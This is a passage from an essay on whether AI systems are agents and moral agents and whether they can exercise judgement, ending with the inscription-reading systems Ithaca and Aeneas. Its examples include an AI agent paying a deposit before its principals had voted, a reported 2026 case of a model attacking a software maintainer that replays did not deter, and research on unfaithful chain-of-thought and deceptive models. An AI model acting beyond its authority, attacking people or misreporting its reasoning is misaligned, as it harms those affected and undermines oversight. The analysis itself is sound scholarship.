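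But suppose the developers retrain the model every year on the latest repayment records. The next round of training will lower the group's score to about 0.1. The system made up of the score and its retraining then passes the test, because it has changed its policy in response to its outputs having different effects. Its goal is to match the default figures, regardless of whether the bank makes money or the borrowers keep their homes. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the "critic" in a common design for learning systems, a component that predicts how much reward an action will bring. They count it as an agent that aims to make its predictions match the actual rewards.

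Whether the score is an agent therefore depends on where one draws its boundary. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about a thermostat. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in cold weather. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. They consider this important because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. One could object that the engineers do all the adapting in this case, but the objection is weaker when retraining runs automatically. If analysts at the bank choose the new data and decide what counts as a default, they are part of the agent that passes the test.

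Identifying agents can matter for safety. Systems that recommend videos or articles may push people towards extreme views, because extreme views make clicks easier to predict. Earlier researchers proposed to prevent this by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of the user's actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly build such a user model from records of past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the records would change, then the user model, and then the recommendations. The system would therefore still be adapting to its influence on people, but someone who examined only the recommender, and not how the user model was built, would miss this.

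The result also depends on what else the investigator includes in the model. Someone who modelled the mouse experiment without the cheese would conclude that the mouse wanted to be in the right-hand square. The procedure also wrongly treats a person and a robot as a single agent when they pursue exactly the same goal. Kenton and colleagues hope to correct this, but it limits the procedure's use for studying people who work with decision aids, since the aid is supposed to share its user's goal.

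Kenton and colleagues wrote that frozen policies generally fail their test. Executing systems built on language models are an exception, or at least a complication, because their weights stay fixed during a task but what they read changes what they do. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), which builds on the 2022 definition, calls this contextual adaptation. It ranks this below updating the weights, and well below the human ability to examine a whole strategy and discard it. Still, the clerk could test the council's executing system without retraining it, by telling it that deposits are no longer refundable and seeing whether it now waits for the vote.

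The replays of the July incident were close to an experiment of this kind. In the original run, the model changed its tactics when people obstructed it, but in the replays, telling it that the maintainer was real didn't stop its attack. On Kenton's approach, this suggests that the model's policy depended on getting the code accepted and hardly at all on the maintainer's interests. But the test requires the system to be aware of the change, which the replays could not guarantee.

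### Agency profiles

Both tests classify a system as an agent or something else, even if the answer comes as a probability. Dung proposes an agency profile instead, with five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness.** At the minimal level, a system seeks or maintains certain states in many different situations, as even bacteria do. At a high level, it represents how valuable an outcome is and which actions lead to it, and doesn't merely repeat what has paid off before. Psychologists can tell the difference in animals by spoiling a reward and watching whether the animal stops working for it.
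- **Autonomy.** A minimally autonomous system can start acting without anyone setting it off. A highly autonomous one also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in.
- **Efficacy.** This is the ability to affect the world without somebody else carrying out the act. People with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, have little of it, although they score high on everything else.
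- **Planning.** A system that plans has learned to take steps that are worthwhile only because of what they lead to.
- **Intentionality.** By this Dung means acting for reasons, which on his demanding reading involves beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons.

Goal-directedness is Dung's basic requirement for agency. A robot that moved entirely at random would start by itself and knock things over, but Dung wouldn't count it as an agent because its movements would serve no goal.

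Some of Dung's examples are out of date. He wrote when the best-known language model was a chatbot, and he said that ChatGPT lacked autonomy because it did nothing until somebody typed a prompt. He also said that language models lacked efficacy because they produced only text, but he made an exception for models "augmented in some way", which covers every executing system. Chai and Railton's *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026) reports that companies already use systems such as Claude Code in software engineering, research and office work.

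So efficacy has risen a great deal. Autonomy has risen less, according to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI. Ferreira observes that current systems can pursue a long task by themselves, but that most still start in response to something external, such as a request, an event or a schedule. A schedule is rather weak evidence of dependence, though, because a system that checks the clerk's inbox every hour and deals with what it finds doesn't need her to prompt it.

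Chai, a computer scientist, and Railton, a philosopher, list seven capacities: representation of the environment, the system's own state and its possible actions; goal-directedness; expectation; decision-making; planning and self-monitoring; learning; and autonomy. A system uses its representations and goals to estimate the value of each option, chooses one, and learns when the result differs from what it expected. A sponge larva scores low on these capacities overall. It can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. Programs that recognise handwritten digits do less, and people don't usually call them agents, because they only predict or categorise.

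The table applies both lists to the council's three decision aids, assuming that nobody retrains the dating score and that the adviser can't use other software. Efficacy and intentionality appear only on Dung's list, and representation, expectation and decision-making appear only on Chai and Railton's. Learning is on both lists, but Dung treats it as part of autonomy, while Chai and Railton treat it as a separate capacity.

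| Capacity | Dating score | Adviser | Executing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Pigment and brushwork in one image | The file, the conversation and much general knowledge | The same, plus results from other software |
| Goal-directedness | None | Some: it keeps to the user's request through a long exchange | More: it tries another route when one fails |
| Expectation and decision-making | None: it returns whatever number the weights produce | It compares options in words, for somebody else to choose | It compares possible steps and takes one |
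| Planning | None | It can write a plan | It carries out a plan and revises it |
| Learning | None | Within the conversation | Within the task, including from its own failures |
| Autonomy | None: staff submit each image | Low: it waits for a question | Moderate: it needs a task or a trigger, then works alone |
| Efficacy | None: people act on the number | None without a reader who acts on the advice | Considerable: it sends emails and spends money |
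| Intentionality | None | Disputed | Disputed |

### Using a profile

Dung's rule for comparing profiles is that one system is more of an agent than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. By this rule, the executing system is more of an agent than the adviser, provided it scores no lower on the disputed last row. Both are more of an agent than the dating score. The adviser and the sponge larva can't be ranked by this rule, because the larva scores higher on autonomy and efficacy and the adviser scores higher on planning. Ranking them would require deciding how much each dimension counts, and neither list includes weights.

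The table also helps with the clerk's remark that "the system decided to book". Unlike the dating score, the system did decide in the thin sense of the third row, because it compared possible steps and took one. But its efficacy came from the city, which had given it an email account and a means of payment. The same language model could serve as the adviser without those permissions and as the executing system with them. So the profile belongs to the whole arrangement, as it does with Kenton's retrained score, and the city could lower it by cancelling the card.

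Something with a high agency profile can still be an instrument, as Aristotle shows with the ship's lookout, a person he counts as an instrument of the helmsman. Miehling and colleagues distinguish autonomy about means from autonomy about ends, and their definition of agency requires only autonomy about means. Chai and Railton note that people still set most AI systems' goals and leave the systems to work out sub-goals and plans. So Harari's claim that AI is not a tool doesn't follow from his claim that it is an agent.

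A profile doesn't measure reliability either. The dating score has almost no agency, but it may be the most trustworthy of the three aids at its own task. The profile does help the staff decide how to check each aid. They can test the score on murals whose dates they know. With the executing system, they also need to find out how it responds to obstacles, and to limit what it can do before anyone notices.

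Dung thinks minimal goal-directedness is necessary but not sufficient for moral status based on agency, because a system without goals has no interests that could rest on its agency. He also thinks that at least four of the five dimensions bear on whether an AI system might seek power against people's wishes. Low autonomy and efficacy would make this harder, but people could still use such a system to do harm, or it could deceive its users into acting for it. Neither list covers who should be held responsible for the lost deposit.

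Ferreira objects to treating agency as a sum of components. A system with memory, tools, planning and goals may still behave badly as an agent, because what matters is how these are organised. Chai and Railton would partly agree, since they describe their capacities as a connected set. But Ferreira also stresses the ability to judge whether to act now, ask first, wait or do nothing, which has no separate row in either list. He calls this the "activation problem". The council's executing system found a contractor, filled in the form and paid the deposit without a mistake, but did so before the council had voted.

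## Acting for reasons and being a moral agent

If the clerk had booked the contractor herself, a councillor could have asked her why. She might have answered that good contractors get booked up early, and the councillor could have replied that this was a poor reason to commit the city's money before the vote. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe based her account of action on this kind of question in *Intention* (1957). As Wong explains in *Interrogating artificial agency*, Anscombe held that people act intentionally if they can say, from their own point of view, why they are doing something, even if they hadn't thought about the answer beforehand. If somebody's hand rises because a magnetic pulse has stimulated her brain, she has no such answer, because the movement happened to her.

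In 1963 the American philosopher Donald Davidson added that a person acts for a reason only if that reason causes the action. On his account, a reason is a desire paired with a belief. The clerk wants the screen up by June and believes that booking now will achieve this. If she booked because the contractor is her cousin, the June deadline would still justify the booking, but it wouldn't be her reason for booking.

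The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard requires more of an agent. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) she argues that an animal acts on its desires, whereas a person can step back from a desire, ask whether it is a reason to act, and then endorse or reject it. The clerk can notice that she wants to help her cousin, decide that this is a bad reason to spend public money, and ring somebody else. Jeff Sebo drew a similar distinction at the symposium that Facal summarises, calling an agent "intentional" if it has beliefs, desires and intentions, and "rational" if it can also revise them in the light of reasons.

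Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems meet even Davidson's standard. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) defines a belief as a representation of how things are and a desire as a representation of how they should be, and thinks that many AI systems plausibly have both. He cites researchers who found units inside language models that reliably encode places and dates. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) concludes that the language models and reinforcement learners of the time had no beliefs, desires or intentions on either of two leading theories of mind. If she is right, they weren't moral agents either. But many critics think AI systems would fall short of moral agency even if they had beliefs and desires.

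### Borrowed goals

Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, grants AI systems a minimal kind of agency and denies them the moral kind. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The more autonomous AI systems pursue goals, and can do so in conditions that nobody planned for.
2. People set those goals when they design the system. Any goals it sets for itself are sub-goals of theirs.
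3. An agent has the more advanced agency that moral responsibility requires only if it pursues goals of its own.
4. So AI systems are not morally responsible for what they do.

Her main example is software that monitors a user's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the evidence is unclear. Nobody can make sense of this overestimate from the program's workings alone, but it makes sense once one knows that the designers wanted people to seek help.

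Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives a reason to take the first premise more seriously than Popa's word "minimal" suggests. He compares supervised learning, in which a system learns to reproduce answers that its trainers have marked as correct, with reinforcement learning, in which it tries things out and learns which of them lead to reward. He argues that only reinforcement learning produces agents, because only its training responds to what an output is good for. If a chess program has learned this way, the fact that a move tends to lead to a win helps to explain why the program makes it. That is at least close to acting on a fact that favours the action. But Popa can accept this, since a person still decided that winning should earn the reward.

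But people didn't choose their most basic goals either. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada imagines an agent that gets more reward for cheese than for grapes. It can pick grapes by accident or out of ignorance, but if it knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it will always pick cheese. It can't learn to prefer grapes, because all its learning is aimed at getting more reward. Giving it a second reward function for choosing the first would only raise the same problem about the second. Sripada concludes that no reinforcement learner is truly responsible for what it does, and that this includes human beings if they are reinforcement learners too, which he considers an open empirical question.

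Popa would answer that nobody designed human beings for a purpose, whereas a machine's goals belong to its makers. That difference is real, but it's hard to see why it should settle who is a moral agent. Suppose an official cuts off a family's water because his superior told him to, and he only ever follows orders at work. His goals there belong entirely to someone else, but he is still a moral agent because he could have thought about what he was doing and refused. The argument therefore depends on the third premise, which is more plausible if it concerns the ability to reject a goal, as Korsgaard's account does, rather than where the goal came from.

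Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, think AI systems fail this revised test as well. They compare current systems to people who grew up under strong oppression and had their values imposed on them, except that the systems also lack the ability to criticise those values. *Against Coercion* (2026) sets a lower standard, on which an agent is weakly responsive to reasons if there is at least one situation in which it would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it. According to the paper, current language models arguably already show some responsiveness by that standard.

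In replays of the July 2026 attack, a plain instruction not to attack usually stopped the model, but evidence that the software maintainer was a real person never did. In this one scenario, the model seems to have responded to the order, but not to the harm, as a reason to stop, rather like the official. It may have processed the replay as a possible simulation. But the official is a moral agent because he could also respond to the harm, and the replays give no evidence that the model could.

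### Consciousness, and whether anything matters to the system

Many people would say that a machine can't be a moral agent because there is nobody in there. Formosa and colleagues report a more careful version as the standard view, following the philosopher Kenneth Himma:

1. A moral agent must be able to deliberate rationally and to recognise what morality requires.
2. Both abilities depend on consciousness, so there must be something it is like to be a moral agent.
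3. AI systems are not conscious.
4. So AI systems are not moral agents.

A related complaint is that nothing matters to an AI system. Clémence Bergerot, who studies reinforcement learning, told the May 2026 symposium that an agent's goals should concern outcomes that matter to the agent itself. This is a different condition from consciousness. Formosa and colleagues describe a bacterium that keeps adjusting to its surroundings in order to survive. Success matters to it in that it dies if it fails, although it probably feels nothing. The council's executing system loses nothing if the screen never goes up. But mattering in the bacterium's sense can't be what makes something a moral agent, because bacteria are poor candidates for moral agency.

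In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) offers companies as a counterexample to the second premise. He argues that economists and political scientists can't explain what some organisations do without treating them as agents with beliefs and goals. If a science needs a property to explain what it studies, as physics needs gravity, that is a provisional reason to think the property is real. So people have a provisional reason to think that some organisations really are agents.

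A group can be committed to something that none of its members believes, so talk of a company's beliefs isn't always shorthand for its members' beliefs. Suppose a committee of three must put a screen over a picture if three conditions are met: the picture demeans people, it upsets visitors, and the screen won't damage the wall. Each member doubts a different condition, so each condition passes by two votes to one. The committee must therefore order a screen, although every member thinks the rules don't require it.

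In *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2018), List also argues tentatively that groups have no consciousness of their own. He thinks a company can still be a moral agent under certain conditions, but only if it can reason about what it ought to do, which takes more than intentional agency. If he is right on both points, the second premise is false. The weakness of the example is that a company relies on conscious people to consider whether a plan is wrong. Semler notices this and aims to show that an agent could be a moral agent even if no part of it were conscious.

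Semler considers four capacities that moral agency plausibly requires, also listed in her article *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025): intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. Drivers brake intentionally without being conscious of each press of the pedal. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack her passport accordingly, without the belief feeling like anything. Moral concepts look harder to have without consciousness, because it seems odd that a being that had never felt pain could grasp why cruelty is wrong. Semler replies that people already think about other people's pain without feeling it, and that someone who has never lost anybody can still have the concept of grief.

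Semler's examples show that particular beliefs and actions need no accompanying feeling, but not that a being could have only beliefs and actions of this kind. She argues for that further claim by asking readers to imagine such a being, and she grants that consciousness helps some beings acquire the capacities. A critic could answer that the person without grief understands it because she has been sad about other things. The argument from consciousness depends on the disputed premise that moral agency requires consciousness, so even if machines certainly lacked consciousness, that alone would not show that they couldn't be moral agents.

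### Answering for what one does

People who do wrong can explain themselves, apologise or insist that they were right. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can do none of this in earnest:

1. Only an agent that takes on commitments, and can answer for them, is morally responsible.
2. Such an agent needs thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
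3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither the thoughts nor the ability.
5. So language models are not morally responsible.

Keshet explains the second premise with the example of a thermometer that shows 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake, whereas a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't one is mistaken.

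He supports the fourth premise by arguing that a model picks each fragment of text partly at random, and that picking at random is not choosing. He is right about randomness, but a description of the mechanism can't show by itself that nothing else is going on. Semler borrows an example from the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, who point out that a piano can produce harmony even though one can also describe it as hammers striking strings. List makes a similar point about levels of description. On his view, a system has free will if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an intentional agent that chooses between alternatives and whose goals and beliefs make the difference to what it does. He doesn't claim that any current system meets this condition.

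Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. He says that the models learn statistical regularities in language and not truth, but developers now also reward them for correct answers in mathematics and programming. These objections do not undermine the point about ownership. A model can write "I am sorry, I should have waited", but nobody has shown that in doing so it regards the booking as something it did and must put right. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise, and the strongest part of that premise concerns regarding an action as one's own.

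In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders rejected the first step of arguments like this. They wrote that whether something is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to look at. At a suitable level, an agent is anything that interacts with its surroundings, can operate without outside direction and learns from experience. If its actions can do moral good or harm, it is a moral agent, even without a mind or free will. The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson objected that this level leaves out who designed the system and what purposes it serves, and Popa agrees.

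Floridi and Sanders give people a way to say that a program did something bad without claiming that it meant to. But they separate moral agency from responsibility, so they don't really contradict Keshet, who writes about responsibility. Their mindless agents are not moral agents in the sense used here, because nobody could properly blame them. Floridi's later description of language models as showing "agency without intelligence", which Formosa and colleagues quote, fits minimal agency much better.

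### Semler's two kinds of moral agent

Semler's account allows for moral agents that fall between a mindless program and a fully responsible adult. She calls a being a "deontic" moral agent if its actions can be morally right or wrong, and a "responsible" moral agent if others can also properly blame it for them. A deontic agent must act intentionally and have moral concepts, and a responsible agent must also respond to and understand moral reasons.

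Semler's argument for separating the two starts with a man who steals his colleague's dog under coercion. Taking the dog was wrong, but he isn't to blame. If a single action can be wrong without anyone being to blame, there could also be agents who are never to blame for the wrong things they do. She thinks children are such agents. When a child called Suzie punches a classmate, adults say it was wrong and mean it, although they don't hold Suzie responsible as they would an adult. One might reply that Suzie is just slightly responsible. Semler accepts that responsibility comes in degrees, but she thinks a being is either open to this kind of moral assessment or it isn't.

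On her account, a toddler isn't even a deontic agent, because a toddler acts intentionally but has no moral concepts yet. But a toddler is conscious, cares about many things, and has goals that nobody programmed. According to the arguments from borrowed goals and consciousness, machines lack these features. Since a toddler has all of them and still isn't a moral agent, they can't be enough for moral agency.

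Unlike the toddler, a language model can explain at length why punching people is wrong, but it is unclear whether it intends anything. Semler concludes that the systems she examined were neither kind of moral agent, because they lacked the mental states needed for intentional action and had only a minimal level of the required moral competence. She sees no barrier in principle to a later system qualifying.

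### Stated reasons and the process behind them

The council's adviser looks like an excellent agent by Anscombe's standard, because it answers "Why?" with two pages of reasons. But by Davidson's distinction, those reasons may justify the screen without being what led the adviser to recommend it.

Researchers have tested whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that guided its decision by studying its "chain of thought", the working it writes out before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls such an explanation faithful if it identifies every causally important factor and correctly describes how those factors guided the decision. In a common experiment, researchers ask a model a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the hint makes the model switch to C, they check whether the working mentions the hint. *From Decorative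 to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues on models trained to reason. When these models relied on a hint, the proportion of cases in which their working disclosed this was often below 20 per cent.

Other researchers have examined what happens inside the models. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes how Anthropic traced the computation in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases, the model had been given an answer and invented plausible steps leading to it, while a different computation produced its output. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues in which models kept "reasoning" long after they had settled on an answer.

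*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also reports, however, that the working tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, as people need paper for long division. And a model that doesn't mention a hint may have left something out without making anything up. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a suggestion by Zaman and Srivastava that limits on computation can cut the account short. Requiring an explanation to include every important factor is also very strict, and few people could do it when explaining their own votes. Davidson's standard is easier to meet, since the stated reason only has to be one that actually moved the agent.

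The adviser's case is still worrying, because recommending a screen probably doesn't require pages of working, as a hard proof does. If the adviser says it relied on the wishes of the farm workers' descendants, the staff can run a rough check by editing the file so that the descendants want the mural left uncovered, then asking again. If the adviser still recommends a screen and gives new reasons for it, the descendants' wishes probably had little effect on the original recommendation.

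If the recommendation changes, the adviser is responsive to that consideration, but it may still have no goal of its own. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), which applies Davidson's distinction to models that deceive, points out that instructions and training can fully explain such behaviour without the model having any further objective of its own. According to the paper, no known experiment on deceptive behaviour has ruled this out.

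Unfaithful reasons are a particular problem for answerability. *Two kinds of purposive action* observes that people who act for reasons characteristically know that they could explain themselves if they had to. People sometimes get their own reasons wrong, but when others press them, they can come to see, for example, that they voted out of spite. Pressing a language model produces more text, which may be no better connected to the original decision than its first answer was.

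### Minimal agency without moral agency

Popa takes her conditions for minimal agency from the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. A system must be distinct from its surroundings, do something in them by itself, and do so according to some goal or norm. The council's executing system meets all three conditions, as its booking showed, but they don't require it to be able to consider whether it should book anyone at all.

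To be a moral agent, the system would have to see the council's right to decide as a reason to wait, and be able to act on that reason even when waiting made its task harder. A rule in its instructions against paying deposits before a vote would have prevented this mistake, but the system could follow that rule as it follows any other order, without seeing the reason behind it. It would also have to be able to recognise the early booking as its own wrong and change what it did next as a result. A written apology is poor evidence of that, since the model could produce one without changing in any other way.

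## Judgement and calculation, with history as the test case

A rule against paying deposits before a vote would have saved the city its money, but no rule suits every case. If the plaster had started to crumble and only one firm could come that month, paying at once might have been right. Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, in the fourth century BC, that laws are general, so sooner or later a case comes up that the lawmaker didn't foresee. He thought a fair judge should then decide as the lawmaker would have if he had been there. He compared this to the soft lead ruler that builders on the island of Lesbos bent to the shape of each stone.

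Practical wisdom (*phronesis*) was Aristotle's term for the ability to deliberate well about how to live and act. It takes experience of particular cases, which is why he thought young people could be excellent at geometry but not practically wise. It also takes good aims. He called the mere ability to achieve one's aims, good or bad, cleverness. By this standard, the council's executing system was clever when it found a second contractor, but we can't tell from that whether its aims were good.

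### What critics think calculation lacks

Immanuel Kant argued that rules can never replace judgement, because somebody has to recognise the cases to which a rule applies. A second rule for recognising those cases would also require judgement to apply, and so on without end. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) he concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise but cannot learn from instructions. A doctor may know all the rules in the textbook and still misapply them.

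In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant later distinguished two ways of judging. In determining judgement, a person already has a concept and decides whether a case falls under it. If city policy forbids "demeaning images" in public buildings, a councillor makes this kind of judgement when asking whether the mural is one of them. In reflecting judgement, a person has the case and must find a concept for it, as when a councillor looks at the painted hedge and wonders whether it was an apology, a cover-up or a repair.

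Dumouchel (2019), in *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, applied Kant's argument to AI. He granted that machines often apply rules extremely well, but said they have much more trouble telling when a rule applies. He also described judging as finding a new rule in an exceptional case, as courts sometimes do when they set a precedent. He wrote that AI systems couldn't do this, partly because each had only one point of view, which its training kept reinforcing. He thought this resulted from how people had chosen to build the systems and might not last.

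Part of his description is now out of date, since a language model can argue a case from several points of view and explain why the case may be an exception. The regress of rules is also a better argument against hand-written programs than against trained models. A model that has learned from examples sorts a new case without looking up a further rule, and people presumably do something similar. So Kant's argument shows that judgement can't consist entirely of stated rules, but not that a machine can't have judgement.

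The political philosopher Hannah Arendt used the contrast between judgement and calculation to criticise the American government. In 1971 newspapers published parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of American policy in Vietnam. Arendt read the officials' lists of options, with percentages for risks and returns, and wrote in *Lying in Politics* that one might think a computer had been let loose in Southeast Asia. The officials "did not judge; they calculated." She thought they were looking for laws of human affairs as dependable as those of physics, even though political events could always have turned out differently. In other work she followed Kant in describing judgement as thinking about a matter from other people's standpoints. A percentage doesn't supply those standpoints, although someone who has considered them might still use one.

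Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discussed the contrast in *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976). In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' remarks into questions, and was disturbed that people confided in it. In the book he recalls that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, asked what judges know that people cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum replied that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to human concerns, because the computer would not have lived a human life. He also held that people ought not to give computers certain decisions even if computers could make them, a claim that better computers can't refute because it isn't about what they can do.

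*The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, gives perhaps the most exact account of what calculation lacks. Smith calls what computers do "reckoning", which means working with representations without any commitment to whether the world is as they represent it. He defines judgement as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". A system capable of judgement must distinguish things from its representations of them, and what is actual from what is merely possible, and it must care about the difference. The model behind the council's dating score does none of this, and will return a number even if a member of staff mistakenly submits a photograph of a postcard of the mural.

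Smith didn't claim that only humans could judge, and he admitted that they often fall short of his ideal. Not everyone accepts that ideal. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that reason is "nothing but reckoning", and a utilitarian who thinks the right act is the one with the best total consequences may see moral choice as a very hard calculation. Even someone who shares Smith's ideal needs to know how well people judge in practice, and there is a good deal of evidence about that.

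### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, for instance about how students would do in their courses or whether prisoners would break parole. He reported that the formulas did at least as well as the experts in all but one study.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove, David Zald and colleagues, is the main meta-analysis comparing experts' predictions with those made by formulas and other mechanical methods. It pools the results of 136 studies. On average, the mechanical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate. They did substantially better than the experts in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about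 equal. More experienced experts did not close the gap, and experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview.

Robyn Dawes, another American psychologist, showed in 1979 that even a formula that gave every factor the same weight could beat experts. A likely explanation is that people are inconsistent. They may reach different verdicts on the same file on different days, or give too much weight to one vivid detail, whereas a formula treats identical files identically. But someone first has to choose the factors. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan wrote that the whole trick was to decide which variables to look at and then to know how to add. Of these two steps, only the first requires judgement in Kant's sense.

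These results should worry anyone who defends human judgement for its flexibility. Meehl gave the standard example of why flexibility matters. A formula may predict that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. In practice, though, people find such exceptions too often. Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported in 1989 that clinicians who were free to override a formula generally did worse than the formula alone.

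The studies, however, cover questions where an expert's verdict can be compared with a fact, such as whether the patient recovered or the prisoner reoffended, and where there are many similar cases. Grove and colleagues looked at medical and psychological diagnosis and at predictions of human health and behaviour, and they left out subjects such as weather, horse races and share prices. No later event will reveal whether a city should cover a mural, so nobody can fit a formula to a record of correct answers. Meehl's formulas also differ from the percentages that Arendt mocked, because researchers could check the formulas against hundreds of recorded outcomes, while the officials had no set of comparable past wars to check their percentages against.

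The evidence gives people a strong reason to use a tested formula for predicting something they can later check, even if the case feels special. It doesn't show that a formula can replace people in choosing what to predict or deciding how much the prediction should count.

### Asking a model for judgement

Developers of language models now explicitly ask for judgement. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can "exercise good judgment" in situations their instructions don't address. This is close to what Aristotle's fair judge does in asking what the lawmaker would have wanted. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) reports that the company says its current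 models don't yet fully meet the new Spec and that it is exploring new ways to train them.

The Spec also limits how far a model should use its judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against two opposite faults. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases its users didn't anticipate. But a model that privately decides what somebody "really" wants undermines that person by "substituting its own judgment". If a user wants to send an angry email, the model may point out that she could regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of her regret as a decision she has already made. OpenAI therefore wants models to judge what people mean and what they would want to know, but to leave the choice to them. If the clerk's system had worked this way, it would have asked her about the deposit.

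Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle hard cases. This is a serious fault if Kant was right that people improve their judgement by studying examples. Mowshowitz also contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. That emphasis recalls Aristotle's view that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

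A model that did all this well would be deciding particular cases well where no rule settles them, which is judgement in the ordinary sense. Smith's sense also requires commitment, and a model might produce the same words by reckoning without it. But people can't inspect one another's commitments either, so they infer a colleague's good judgement from her conduct, such as going back to check a figure that looks wrong or sticking to an unwelcome conclusion when doing so is to her disadvantage. Similar conduct from a model, across many unfamiliar cases, would be some evidence of commitment, and it seems unreasonable to rule out that evidence in advance.

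The replays of the July 2026 attack suggest the opposite for one model. Claude Mythos 5's statements about the harm seem to have had no effect on its actions, which is roughly what Smith meant by reckoning, though the model may have suspected it was in a simulation. OpenAI's Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, addresses that problem with a rule that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when a task looks like a test. The rule is sensible, but a system with judgement in Smith's sense would need it less, because it would already care whether the person affected was real.

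### How Ithaca and Aeneas read inscriptions

Historians ask some questions whose answers a researcher can check, such as which letters once filled a gap in a text, and others about what a text meant and why somebody wrote it. Two systems for studying ancient inscriptions show how far calculation can go in answering the first kind.

Ancient inscriptions are texts written on durable materials such as stone, metal and pottery. Many are broken, many have moved from their original sites, and radiocarbon dating doesn't work on stone. Specialists therefore look for parallels, other inscriptions with similar wording or standard phrases. In *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks*, Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues (2022) describe Ithaca, a system that restores Greek inscriptions and assigns them a place and date of origin. They trained it on texts from a collection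 of 78,608 inscriptions that scholars had already transcribed.

Ithaca turns the letters and words of a damaged text into lists of numbers, and its layers calculate how relevant different parts of the text are to one another. Three small networks use the result. One proposes the missing letters, another gives a probability to each of 84 regions of the ancient Mediterranean world, and the third gives a probability to each of the 160 decades between 800 BC and AD 800. During training, the researchers hid up to half of a text and adjusted the network until it got better at guessing what they had hidden. For places and dates, they trained it to match what scholars had concluded. If scholars had dated a text to between 300 and 250 BC, for example, the target was a probability of 20 per cent for each of the five decades.

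The program shows a historian its 20 most probable restorations, and it can highlight the words that most influenced a result. It dated one Athenian inscription to 413 BC and highlighted the name Nikias and the word for "generals". Nikias was a commander in the Athenian expedition to Sicily, which the inscription concerns, and historians had dated the text to 414–413 BC. A historian can check clues like these, which makes the date more useful than it would be alone.

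Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) describes Aeneas, a later system for Latin. Its developers assembled more than 176,000 inscriptions and added a search for parallels. The network gives each inscription a long list of numbers that reflects its wording, date, place and relation to other texts. It then retrieves the inscriptions with the most similar lists, so it can find a relevant text that a search for exact words would miss. It also uses photographs to help work out where an inscription came from.

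Aeneas can fill gaps of unknown length, which Ithaca originally couldn't. Its first 20 suggestions include the correct restoration 73 per cent of the time for gaps of up to ten characters, and 58 per cent of the time when the length is unknown. It assigns 72 per cent of inscriptions to the correct Roman province, out of 62.

### The tests with historians

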